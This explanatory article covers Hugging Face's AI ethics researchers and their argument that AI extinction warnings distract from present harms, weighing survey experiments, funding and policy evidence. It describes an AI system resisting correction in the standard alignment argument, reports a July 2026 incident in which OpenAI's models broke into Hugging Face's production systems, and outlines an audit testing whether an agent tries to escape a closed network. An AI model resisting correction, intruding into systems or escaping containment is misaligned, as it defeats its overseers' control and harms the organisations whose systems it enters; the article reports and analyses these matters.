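# Hugging Face's open-science ethics and its rejection of the existential-risk framing of AI

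## Hugging Face, its ethics researchers and the extinction debate

Hugging Face is an American company that runs the main website for sharing AI models. It has also employed AI ethics researchers, among them Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni, who became known in 2023 for opposing the idea that AI's chief danger is human extinction. They argue that such warnings draw attention away from the harms AI systems already cause: discrimination, labour exploitation, use of people's data without consent, misinformation and pollution. They and their colleagues propose instead that developers document their models, measure how much energy the models use, and release them openly enough for outsiders to inspect.

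### The company and the Hub

Clément Delangue (now chief executive), Thomas Wolf (chief scientist) and Julien Chaumond (chief technology officer), three French entrepreneurs living in New York, founded Hugging Face in 2016, according to *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026). Their first product was a chatbot app for teenagers. They published the model behind it for other programmers to use, then gave up the app and built a platform for machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules.

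Hugging Face's platform, the Hub, hosts trained models. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training has adjusted until the model does its task well. A developer uploads the file to a page on the Hub, and anyone can download it, run it, adapt it to a new task and upload the altered version. Datasets and small demonstration applications have similar pages. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive said the Hub had more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*).

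People often use "open" loosely for everything on Hugging Face's site, whether it is open-weight or open-source. A developer who releases open weights publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. An open-source release also includes the code and enough information about the data for others to study the system and rebuild it. Many models called open source are only open-weight, so outsiders can run them but cannot find out what went into them.

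The company also maintains Transformers, a free library of code for loading and running models. Eric Hartford, who created an open-weight model called Dolphin, told Forlini that the library is "the gatekeeper for model releases", because a new model that works with it reaches developers at once. This position gives a firm of about 250 people unusual influence in a debate about ethics. If its staff add a section on known risks or carbon emissions to the standard model page, a large share of people working in AI see it.

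Public models are free to download. Hugging Face writes in *Billing* that it makes money from "advanced features and simple access to compute for AI". Individuals can pay for a PRO subscription with more storage and higher usage limits. Organisations pay for Team or Enterprise plans, which add security controls and a choice of where their data is stored. Private storage beyond the included terabyte costs $18 per terabyte per month at the base price, and customers who run models on the company's hardware pay by use. The developers who upload the models get no share of this revenue. Hartford resents this, and said that a dollar per download of Dolphin would have made him rich.

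Hugging Face's income is modest for such a widely used company. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia's $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang's vision*, puts it at about $150 million a year and reports that the company describes itself as close to profitability. Investors including Salesforce, Google and Nvidia valued it at $4.5 billion in 2023, and Nvidia has since agreed to buy the whole company in a sale due to close in the first half of 2027. More open models mean more customers for storage and computing, so the company has a commercial interest in the open release its staff argue for, though that does not make their arguments wrong.

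### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper and Mitchell's dismissal from Google

The ethics work at Hugging Face owes much to a dispute at Google. Mitchell, a computer scientist who specialises in language, worked at Oregon Health & Science University from 2005 to 2012, where, according to the GoldLab Foundation, she used language processing to detect neurological disorders and developed communication tools for people who cannot speak. She later joined Google, where she and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru led the AI ethics team together for three years.

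In 2020 Gebru and Mitchell wrote a paper about large language models with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Bender's student Angelina McMillan-Major. These models are programs that produce text by predicting which words are likely to follow those they have been given. Google's managers asked that the paper be withdrawn or that Google employees take their names off it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) appeared in March 2021, with Mitchell under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

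Bender and colleagues asked in their subtitle whether language models can be too big, at a time when institutions were competing to train ever larger ones on ever more text. They argued that training consumes a great deal of energy, and that the communities most exposed to the environmental consequences are also the least likely to benefit from the models. They also warned that the larger a collection of internet text grows, the harder it is to know what is in it, and that such text over-represents dominant viewpoints and contains prejudices that can injure marginalised groups. The "parrot" in the title refers to their claim that a language model strings words together according to probabilities, without reference to meaning, and that readers supply the meaning themselves and may trust the result too much.

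None of the dangers they described requires a machine more intelligent than the people who built it. They recommended weighing environmental and financial costs first, selecting and documenting datasets carefully instead of taking in everything on the web, checking before development whether a project serves the people it affects, and pursuing research that does not depend on larger models.

Gebru left Google in December 2020 and Mitchell in February 2021. Both women say Google forced them out over the paper. According to TIME, Google said that Gebru had resigned and that it had fired Mitchell for violating its code of conduct. Mitchell joined Hugging Face later in 2021. When TIME asked her in 2023 what about AI kept her up at night, she said it was "less about the technology itself and more about the culture that is creating it". She called that culture insular and said it disproportionately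 excludes women and people of colour.

The episode most clearly influenced the agenda of Hugging Face's ethics researchers. Documentation and energy measurement, two of the paper's main recommendations, became their two best-known lines of work. The episode may also have affected how they organised themselves. Google had a dedicated ethics team, which lost both its leaders within three months. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1* describes an open group of people from across the company who meet as equals, and calls it "critical that we are not a dedicated team". The group wanted everyone whose decisions touch on ethics to share responsibility for it. That they had Google in mind is a guess, but a reasonable one, since Mitchell was among their colleagues.

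### The researchers

Hugging Face also has a dedicated research team alongside the open group. In Hugging Face's *Machine Learning and Society @ 🤗*, the team's members say they study the technical and social sides of AI together and take part in public policy. Yacine Jernite leads the team, according to Tech Policy Press' *Yacine Jernite*. He took his doctorate at New York University and worked at Facebook's AI laboratory in New York until 2020. He then coordinated the data work for BigScience, the international research workshop that Hugging Face launched in 2021 to build an open language model.

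Mitchell is Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist. Luccioni was its AI and climate lead. She joined after postdoctoral research at the Université de Montréal under Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI who later became one of the most prominent people to warn that AI could cause human extinction. Giada Pistilli, the principal ethicist, is a philosopher with a doctorate from the Sorbonne. She joined in May 2022, works from Paris and also leads the policy on what content the Hub will host.

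Two others work closer to government. Irene Solaiman was head of global policy at the end of 2023, according to SCAI's *Irene SOLAIMAN* (2023), a conference biography from Singapore. At OpenAI, she had earlier studied how to release language models in stages. Avijit Ghosh has worked at the company as an AI policy researcher.

Luccioni has left Hugging Face, and in May 2026 she announced the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory firm in Montréal that helps businesses measure the environmental effects of the AI they use. Her co-founder is Boris Gamazaychikov, formerly head of AI sustainability at the software company Salesforce. The two had already worked together on a Hugging Face project that ranked models by energy efficiency, according to BetaKit's *Ex-Hugging Face, Salesforce leaders partner on AI sustainability venture*. Delangue said in September 2026 that all three Hugging Face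 founders would move to Nvidia with the company, DW reported.

The titles given here for Mitchell, Jernite, Pistilli and Solaiman are the last ones on record and are unconfirmed as of December 2026. The biographies that give the first three their titles are undated, and Solaiman's is three years old. Hugging Face's newer page for what it now calls the AI & Society team has a heading for team members, but only the word "TODO" beneath it.

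Hugging Face is only partly French, though French commentators sometimes treat it as a national champion. Its founders are French and Pistilli works in Paris, but the company has its headquarters in New York, Mitchell works in the United States, and Luccioni worked from Montréal. Mitchell and Luccioni did the most to make the case against extinction warnings, and they made it from North America, mostly in English.

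### The two texts of 2023

They were responding mainly to two public appeals. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. The signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one quickly. They cited "profound risks to society and humanity" (quoted in Goudarzi, 2023), including machine-made propaganda, job losses, non-human minds that might replace people and a loss of control over civilisation. More than 1,000 people signed within days, among them Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The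 research cited in support included the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, which Mitchell had co-written, although she rejected the letter's priorities.

The second appeal followed on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it. Goudarzi lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most of today's AI systems. Bengio signed both appeals.

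The two texts differ in ways that matter for the replies. The March letter contained a demand that would have burdened the companies. The heads of leading laboratories had not signed it, but they did sign the May statement, which contained no specific demand. The letter also covered both near and distant dangers, while the statement mentioned only the most extreme one.

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. It is broader than extinction risk, though writers on the subject often use the two terms interchangeably. If people lived on forever under the control of machines, that would count as an existential catastrophe but not as extinction. The loss of control mentioned in the March letter is an existential risk in this broader sense.

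The usual argument for taking such outcomes seriously concerns alignment, the attempt to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. If developers built a system far more capable than people and got its goals slightly wrong, the system would have reason to resist correction, since correction would prevent it from reaching those goals, and people might be unable to correct it. The system would not have to be malicious for this to happen. Critics can dispute that anyone is close to building such a system, that it would behave in this way, or that the prospect deserves priority over harms people can already observe. The researchers at Hugging Face do not all rely on the same objections.

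Mitchell told TIME it was "great" that companies now said they wanted systems aligned to human values, but added that women and people of colour had been talking about this for twenty years. She complained that the companies reduced the matter to simplified mathematics and did not understand value pluralism, the idea that people hold many different values that no single measure captures. In her view, developers must decide whose values they mean before they can ask whether a system follows them.

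Hugging Face has no single official position on extinction. Mitchell, Luccioni and Pistilli have argued in their own names, in papers, interviews and talks. Delangue speaks as chief executive of a business that depends on open models, and the policy staff write for governments, which want advice on particular rules. Their positions largely overlap but are not identical, and events have put them under strain, including in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Statements by Mitchell or Delangue are therefore evidence of their own views, not of a company position.

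## The argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms

Mitchell and Luccioni usually made their case in reply to a particular text, often in a few sentences to a reporter. No single document contains the whole argument, and their statements differ more than a reader might expect from their shared conclusion.

### The first statements

On 31 March 2023, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported Mitchell's objections to the pause letter. She said it was unclear which systems would count as more powerful than GPT-4. She also said the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and so set priorities that benefited the supporters of its publisher, the Future of Life Institute. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she added.

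Gebru and her three co-writers on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper issued a joint statement the same day through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after leaving Google. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes much of it. The four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real media, and pointed out that they had proposed these in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, and they called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse".

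Their first reason was that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what the systems can do and leads people to imagine a sentient being behind the text. Their second was that it draws attention away from the people responsible for AI's harms. They wrote that these harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", a line quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. If a firm's software rejects job applicants because of their race, people built that software, bought it and decided to rely on it. A warning that AI may escape human control shifts the blame to the machine. The four therefore wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

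Luccioni answered the letter in an essay for WIRED in April 2023, arguing for more transparency and accountability, and for guidelines on deployment, instead of a halt to research. After the extinction statement in May, she told VICE (*AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'*) that it was misleading to rank AI extinction with climate change and pandemics. She called those "very concrete, current risks" and the idea of AI destroying humanity "very hypothetical". The statement actually named pandemics and nuclear war, not climate change. The slip matters a little, because a full-scale nuclear war has never happened either, and few people think governments should ignore it for that reason.

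She also said the public was being led to overlook whether people had consented to the use of their data, whether the systems were legal, and the false information the systems produced. Her suspicion that companies wanted this is a separate claim, because attention can shift without anyone intending it.

Luccioni began her TED talk later that year, *AI Is Dangerous, But Not For The Reasons You Think*, with an email from a stranger who had told her that her work would end humanity. She said that she did not know what would happen in ten or twenty years and that "nobody really does", but that she could examine AI's emissions, its use of artists' work and its discrimination now. She then presented tools for doing so. CodeCarbon, which she helped create, runs alongside a training program and estimates the energy it uses and the carbon it emits. Another tool, "Have I Been Trained?", lets people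 search the datasets behind image generators. When she searched one of them, LAION-5B, for photographs of herself, she found two, along with many of other women, probably also named Sasha. Better tools, she said, might make future models more trustworthy and sustainable, and "maybe less likely to kill us, if that's what you're into". Though she was joking, she was also seriously claiming that work on present harms helps with later ones.

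### The argument in premises

Put together, the statements yield an argument of roughly this form:

1. Public attention, regulators' time and research money are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes a share of them that would otherwise go to present harms.
3. The evidence for present harms is much stronger than the evidence for extinction risk.
4. Work on present harms also reduces the risk of later and larger ones.
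5. Governments, funders and the press therefore have their priorities wrong when they put extinction first.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument differently, as a claim that extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. They ask whether each effect is real, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would harm work on present problems. They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", though they accept that some distraction is possible. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper comes partly from one side of the dispute.

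Swoboda and colleagues apply this method to investment. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion, just as warnings of extinction multiplied. They think ChatGPT led to both, because it attracted investors and frightened people into speaking of extinction. Even if the warnings had brought in money, some of it could have paid for work on present harms.

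### Limited attention

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by the neuroscientist Blake Richards and three co-authors, gives the fullest defence of the claim that attention is scarce. People and institutions can attend to only so many subjects, and they take cues from one another in choosing them, so public discussion tends to gather around a few. A focus on rogue superintelligence could therefore distract regulators and researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

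This is true of attention in general, but the attention given to extinction might come from other AI topics or from subjects unrelated to AI. Suppose a newspaper runs ten articles on AI a month, all about present harms. After an extinction warning it runs twenty, of which eight are about extinction. The share about present harms has fallen from 100 to 60 per cent, but the number has risen from ten to twelve. Someone who complains about the share and someone who denies any loss can both be right. The argument works only if present harms receive less attention than they would have without the warnings, and only evidence can establish that.

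### Effects on public opinion

The best evidence concerns ordinary people. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses beforehand and surveyed 10,800 people. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants from the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 from the United States.

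Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductory texts, one group about AI as a catastrophic threat, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened.

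The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines. The P value is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi corrected it because they were testing many hypotheses at once, and some of many tests will show apparent effects by chance.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect in points | Corrected P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
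| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
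| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The frightening headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but no less capable of causing immediate harm. In the first study, they made people think it more capable of immediate harm as well. In every group of the third study, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

In the second study, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a corrected P value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A critic would predict this effect, since discrimination may look small beside the end of humanity. The larger third study did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from that study's published figures puts the true effect there between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. Participants in the second study rated one statement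 about each kind of outcome, while those in the third rated all the statements. A small contrast effect under some conditions remains possible.

A more basic limit of the design is that participants could give every danger a high rating, whereas a legislator with one free week in the parliamentary calendar has to choose. Participants also read five headlines once, and a year of front pages might affect them differently. When the University of Zurich announced the results, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the same results, goes further and calls the distraction claim untrue. The experiments cannot support that stronger conclusion, because they did not study institutions.

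Extinction warnings may not hold the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have failed to mobilise people in a lasting way because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. They argue that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more, and they tested messages on 1,063 respondents to check this. If they are right, extinction talk diverts less attention from present harms than the critics fear, and people who want strict regulation to protect humanity's survival might do better to talk about present harms, as Mitchell and Luccioni do.

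### Legislators, funders and newsrooms

The critics always worried about regulators as well as the public. DAIR's Dylan Baker told Popular Science that talk of hypothetical risks distracted both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction only in individuals and leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The evidence on those effects is weaker because researchers can't run randomized experiments on parliaments as they can on individuals.

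*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a *Nature* editorial that had called for an end to doomsday talk, notes that extinction had come up in the White House, in Downing Street and at the European Parliament. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers defended this imbalance by saying that national law and existing international processes were better suited to discrimination and misinformation. This is a fair reason for one summit, provided that the national laws follow.

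Some governments have acted on AI's present harms. Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. They also cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords agreed with the critics that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

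Extinction talk did not stop politicians from acting on present harms in these cases, but the cases cannot show how much more they would have done without it. If there had been less talk of extinction in the spring of 2023, Biden's order might have contained stricter rules on discrimination, or it might never have existed. The second possibility is as plausible as the first, since general alarm about AI helped bring the subject to the president's attention.

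Some foundations also continued to commit money to work on AI's present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discriminatory software, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Its grants to DAIR went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work. But a foundation may take many months to decide on a grant, so a shift in priorities that began in mid-2023 might not appear until much later. The grants also don't account for researchers who chose to study extinction because that was where they could find jobs.

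That last effect is close to what the critics mean. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, report a complaint among AI ethics researchers that people worried about extinction were better organised, recruited more successfully among college students and placed sympathisers in influential positions. People on the other side dispute the imbalance. Comparing the careers of graduates in both fields before and after 2023 would help settle the matter and be more informative than a list of grants.

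There is little direct evidence on whether extinction talk distracted newsrooms. Google searches for AI ethics and algorithmic bias rose after the spring of 2023, and several prominent critics of the industry, including Bender, gained Twitter followers faster than before. Searches for copyright tended to be lower when searches about AI extinction were higher, but people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. These figures measure audience interest, which is only loosely connected to what editors assigned. Growing interest in AI as a whole could also have hidden a loss of attention to present harms.

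Many AI ethics researchers do not believe that extinction is a realistic prospect, which weakens a comparison that supporters of extinction warnings sometimes make with environmental politics. People rarely complain that climate change distracts from air pollution or habitat loss, but most environmentalists believe that climate change and air pollution are both real problems, so they have little reason to resent time spent on either.

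### The evidence for each kind of harm, and "hypothetical" in 2026

The critics are right that present harms have better evidence. A researcher can submit identical job applications under different names and count the rejections, or read a data centre's electricity meter, but has no extinctions to count. Stronger evidence for a harm does not make it more important, though. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Reuters that it was sensible to consider "black swan" events, which seem unlikely but would be devastating. Homeowners buy fire insurance for the same reason, even when they have far better evidence of a dripping tap than of a future fire.

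This reply works only if extinction is likely enough to matter. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of outcomes such as human extinction from human-level AI. Anyone who accepts a figure near that has to treat extinction as a priority, but someone who thinks the chance is practically zero can reasonably call the subject a waste of time. Bristow and colleagues consider this one of the main differences between AI safety and AI ethics. People in AI safety think developers will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while people in AI ethics consider the chance of this negligible in the foreseeable future.

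People who agree on the number might still disagree about values. Bristow and colleagues associate safety researchers with a utilitarian concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics researchers with the view that the worst-off should be helped first. Someone who holds the second view may put today's victims first while accepting that far more people will live in the future.

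Luccioni's word "hypothetical" covered several risks, one of which has since occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into what Hugging Face called "part of our production infrastructure", in a notice quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Is AI the End of the World as We Know It?* Unauthorized intrusion by an AI system now belongs on the list of present harms, with discrimination and pollution. Permanent loss of control over AI and human extinction have not happened, and one intrusion is not enough to estimate the probability of either.

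It does weaken the argument in another way. In 2023 a critic could clearly separate observable harms from those of uncontrolled AI. Now researchers can also study the early stages of what safety researchers fear. Luccioni's remark that nobody knows what will happen in ten or twenty years still holds, but it undermines confident reassurance as much as confident alarm.

Critics still object to extinction talk. Goodman (2026) interviewed Gebru for *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, and Gebru now applies the phrase "existential risk" to the heads of the companies. She accuses the firms of "a ploy for regulatory capture", an attempt to control the rules that should restrain them, when existing law could already hold them liable. In *Expert Comment*, the Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue that when companies warn of existential risks from their own technology, the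 public that funds it should demand more than promises of economic growth. Unlike the complaint that the danger is hypothetical, this argument would still hold if the danger were proved real.

### Whether work on present harms reduces later ones

If work on present harms also prevented catastrophe, the critics' priorities would serve everyone and much of the dispute would disappear. There is a serious case that it would. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut co-wrote, argues that the social and political effects of existing AI can worsen other threats to humanity. For example, if recommendation systems spread falsehoods during an international crisis, leaders may misjudge each other, which makes nuclear war more likely. AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks",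 she told Reuters. She objected to how the pause letter had cited the paper.

On this account, a government that reduces misinformation also slightly reduces the chance of war. But the paper mostly treats AI as something that aggravates other dangers. It does not show that the same measures would restrain a system that resists correction, and some plainly would not. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing prejudice and abuse from training data. This may well make a model fairer, but some accounts of existential risk imply that it would do nothing to prevent catastrophe.

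Swoboda and colleagues also examine a broader version of the premise, which holds that AI could endanger humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, greed or bad regulation. According to this argument, there are good reasons to correct these failings anyway, so nobody needs to study takeover scenarios separately. They reply that people may have to study the scenarios to find out which failings matter most. For instance, a regulator who wants to prevent careless delegation to AI must know which tasks are dangerous to delegate.

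So the premise holds for only some work. Liability, outside inspection and limits on what companies may deploy help with both present and later harms. Cleaner datasets and lower emissions mainly address present harms, while research into whether a model hides its intentions mainly addresses later ones. On this basis, the critics can justify giving present harms a large share of attention, but not leaving the research on later harms undone.

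### Status, and the reply that both concerns matter

Nobody argues that concern about surgical errors distracts from concern about hospital infections. The same reformers generally care about both, and a scandal about one helps them address the other. Some people who take extinction risk seriously conclude from cases like this that the AI dispute is really about the standing of two rival groups. In their view, if governments act against extinction risk, they imply that the people who warned of it were right, which gives those people more influence over every other question about AI. Those who dismissed the warnings lose influence, and their causes may too.

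This explains why the quarrel is so bitter even though the two lists of concerns are compatible. Gebru left Google in a dispute over the paper on language models that she and Mitchell co-wrote, and Google fired Mitchell soon afterwards, citing its code of conduct. Two years later, executives who had been building such models received worldwide attention for a single sentence about extinction. Bristow and colleagues record similar resentment among ethics researchers, who struggled for years to get attention and funding, and safety researchers, who felt punished for raising concerns in good faith.

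The status theory is an incomplete account of motives, though. A person who thinks extinction warnings are baseless has an ordinary reason to object when they influence policy, regardless of her own reputation. Influence over policy is also limited. If a government appoints ten advisers on AI and chooses nine for their work on extinction, present harms will get less attention, even if no one intends it. The theory therefore gives the distraction argument a mechanism that the survey experiments did not test.

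The people critics accused of ignoring present harms mostly denied it. In an FAQ about its letter, quoted by Fox Business, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged discrimination, misinformation, concentration of economic power and environmental damage. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. Hendrycks told Popular Science that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and equally reckless to ignore them. Gilardi, too, said the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

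This reply correctly answers the charge that the two concerns exclude each other, but it doesn't settle how to divide a fixed budget between them, and it won't satisfy someone who thinks one of them is imaginary. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Mozilla, raised a different difficulty in a tweet that VICE quoted, asking why something had to be an "existential risk" to matter. Campaigners may care sincerely about both kinds of harm and still lead politicians to believe that only the largest deserves urgent action.

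### A rule for both groups

The two groups support many of the same policies, such as independent audits. The pause letter asked for safety rules that are "rigorously audited and overseen by independent outside experts". Luccioni, who did not want a pause, called in her TED talk for people to track and disclose AI's impacts.

A law could require developers to give outside auditors access to a model before release and to publish the auditors' findings. An auditor could give the model thousands of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and check whether its rankings change. She could also ask for the training records and calculate the energy used. With the same access, she could run the model as an agent (a system that takes actions through software tools) on a closed network, instruct it to stay there, and record whether it tried to leave.

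The first two tests concern present harms and the last concerns loss of control, but all depend on the same legal powers. The auditor needs access that the developer cannot withdraw, freedom to publish bad results, and a regulator who can delay the release. Once a law provides these, adding another test is comparatively easy. Political backing from people who fear extinction would then help support inspections that uncover discrimination, rather than distract from them.

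The groups would still disagree about which models the law should cover. A threshold based on size catches the most powerful systems but misses a small program that sorts job applicants. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing California's bill, which he said concentrated on the largest models although smaller, more specialised ones might prove just as disruptive. A legislature could apply the audit both to models above a certain size and to any model that companies use in hiring, lending or policing. The auditors' attention would be limited too, but the legislature could put in writing how they should divide their time, so that either group could check it.

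## The argument that extinction warnings and AGI talk serve AI companies

Mitchell also thinks that talk of AI ending the world "actually (if perversely) helps the companies promoting it", according to *Margaret Mitchell*, Perrigo's profile of her for TIME. Perrigo places her outside the two usual camps, which expect AI to bring either utopia or disaster, and writes that she thinks AI is less powerful than many people claim.

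### How a warning could help the company that issues it

Warning that a product might end humanity implies that it is extremely powerful, which makes its developers seem exceptional too. An investor who hears that a laboratory fears its own model may conclude that the model is very valuable.

The same talk can obscure who is responsible because, as Mitchell and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-writers complained in 2023, it draws attention away from the people who build and use the software. It can also lead to rules that favour large firms. Lawmakers who believe AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons may license only a few companies to build it, and ask those companies to help write the conditions. A firm with billions in revenue could easily pay $10 million a year for compliance, but the same bill would close a laboratory of twenty people.

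In Bloomberg Technology's *Hugging Face CEO Weighs In on Anthropic AI Model's 'Dangerous' Label* (2026), Delangue said the big laboratories had practised "doom marketing" for years. He was speaking in June 2026, while the American government was scrutinising Anthropic's model Mythos. His example was GPT-2, which OpenAI at first considered too dangerous to release in full. OpenAI published the whole model within a year, in 2019, and it now looks harmless. But OpenAI had feared machine-written propaganda and spam, so the example shows an exaggerated warning about misuse, not about extinction.

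Delangue thought it fair for governments to demand more transparency from AI companies that had themselves publicized the danger and could afford the lawyers. He wanted startups and universities to be exempt from these demands, which is roughly the opposite of the rules the critics fear. This exemption would also benefit Hugging Face, which earns money from small developers.

### AGI as a research goal

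Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a contested term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), whose sixteen co-authors include Mitchell and Ghosh, argues that researchers should give up AGI as their guiding aim. It describes six "traps" that prevent researchers from choosing good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

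| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People share a term and assume they share a goal | Researchers define AGI in conflicting ways, while the press treats it as one known destination |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts make claims hard to test | Researchers credit a model with "imagination" because it links objects to a wider visual context |
| Presuming value-neutrality | People present political or ethical choices as technical ones | Proposals for measuring "universal intelligence" do not examine which abilities society should value |
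| Goal lottery | Incentives or luck select a goal that lacks merit | Researchers chase top benchmark scores that poorly predict performance in real use |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to postpone decisions | Papers promise "generality" without saying whether they mean more tasks, more kinds of data or unfamiliar problems |
| Normalized exclusion | Developers leave affected people and other disciplines out of the choice | Image recognition software mistook Black people for gorillas, and still did so more than eight years after the fault became known |

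OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to press reports that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite, OpenAI also agreed with Microsoft in 2023 that it would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Systems could meet that condition by making money from advertising, for example, without meeting the public definition.

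Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them in different ways, and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. A group working on medical images, for instance, could set a numerical target for reducing the fractures doctors miss, and ask radiologists and patients whether that target is the right one. Funders could spread computing power over several approaches instead of devoting most of it to AGI.

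They also consider the objection that AGI only needs a better definition. One proposal grades AI systems by level, as engineers do with self-driving cars. They concede that such work might avoid some of the traps, but reply that people usually want AGI as a goal because it promises a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. They add that "intelligence" and "generality" have such strong cultural associations that interested parties can attach visions of utopia or catastrophe to them to support "their calls for more power and resources".

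They argue from examples and earlier literature, and do not compare laboratories that pursue AGI with laboratories that don't, so their argument doesn't show how much harm the goal does. Benchmark-chasing and biased image software would exist without the goal of AGI. If the field must have one overarching goal, they propose "the support and benefit of human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI and which OpenAI could adopt without changing anything.

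### Words with two meanings

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, explain how the language of AI produces these effects. A word is polysemous if it has two or more related meanings, which is usually harmless. Strategic polysemy means exploiting those meanings for rhetorical, financial or ideological gain. The speaker benefits from the impressive everyday meaning and can retreat to a narrow technical one when someone objects. When the words are technical terms, LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", a combination of "glossary" and "gaslighting".

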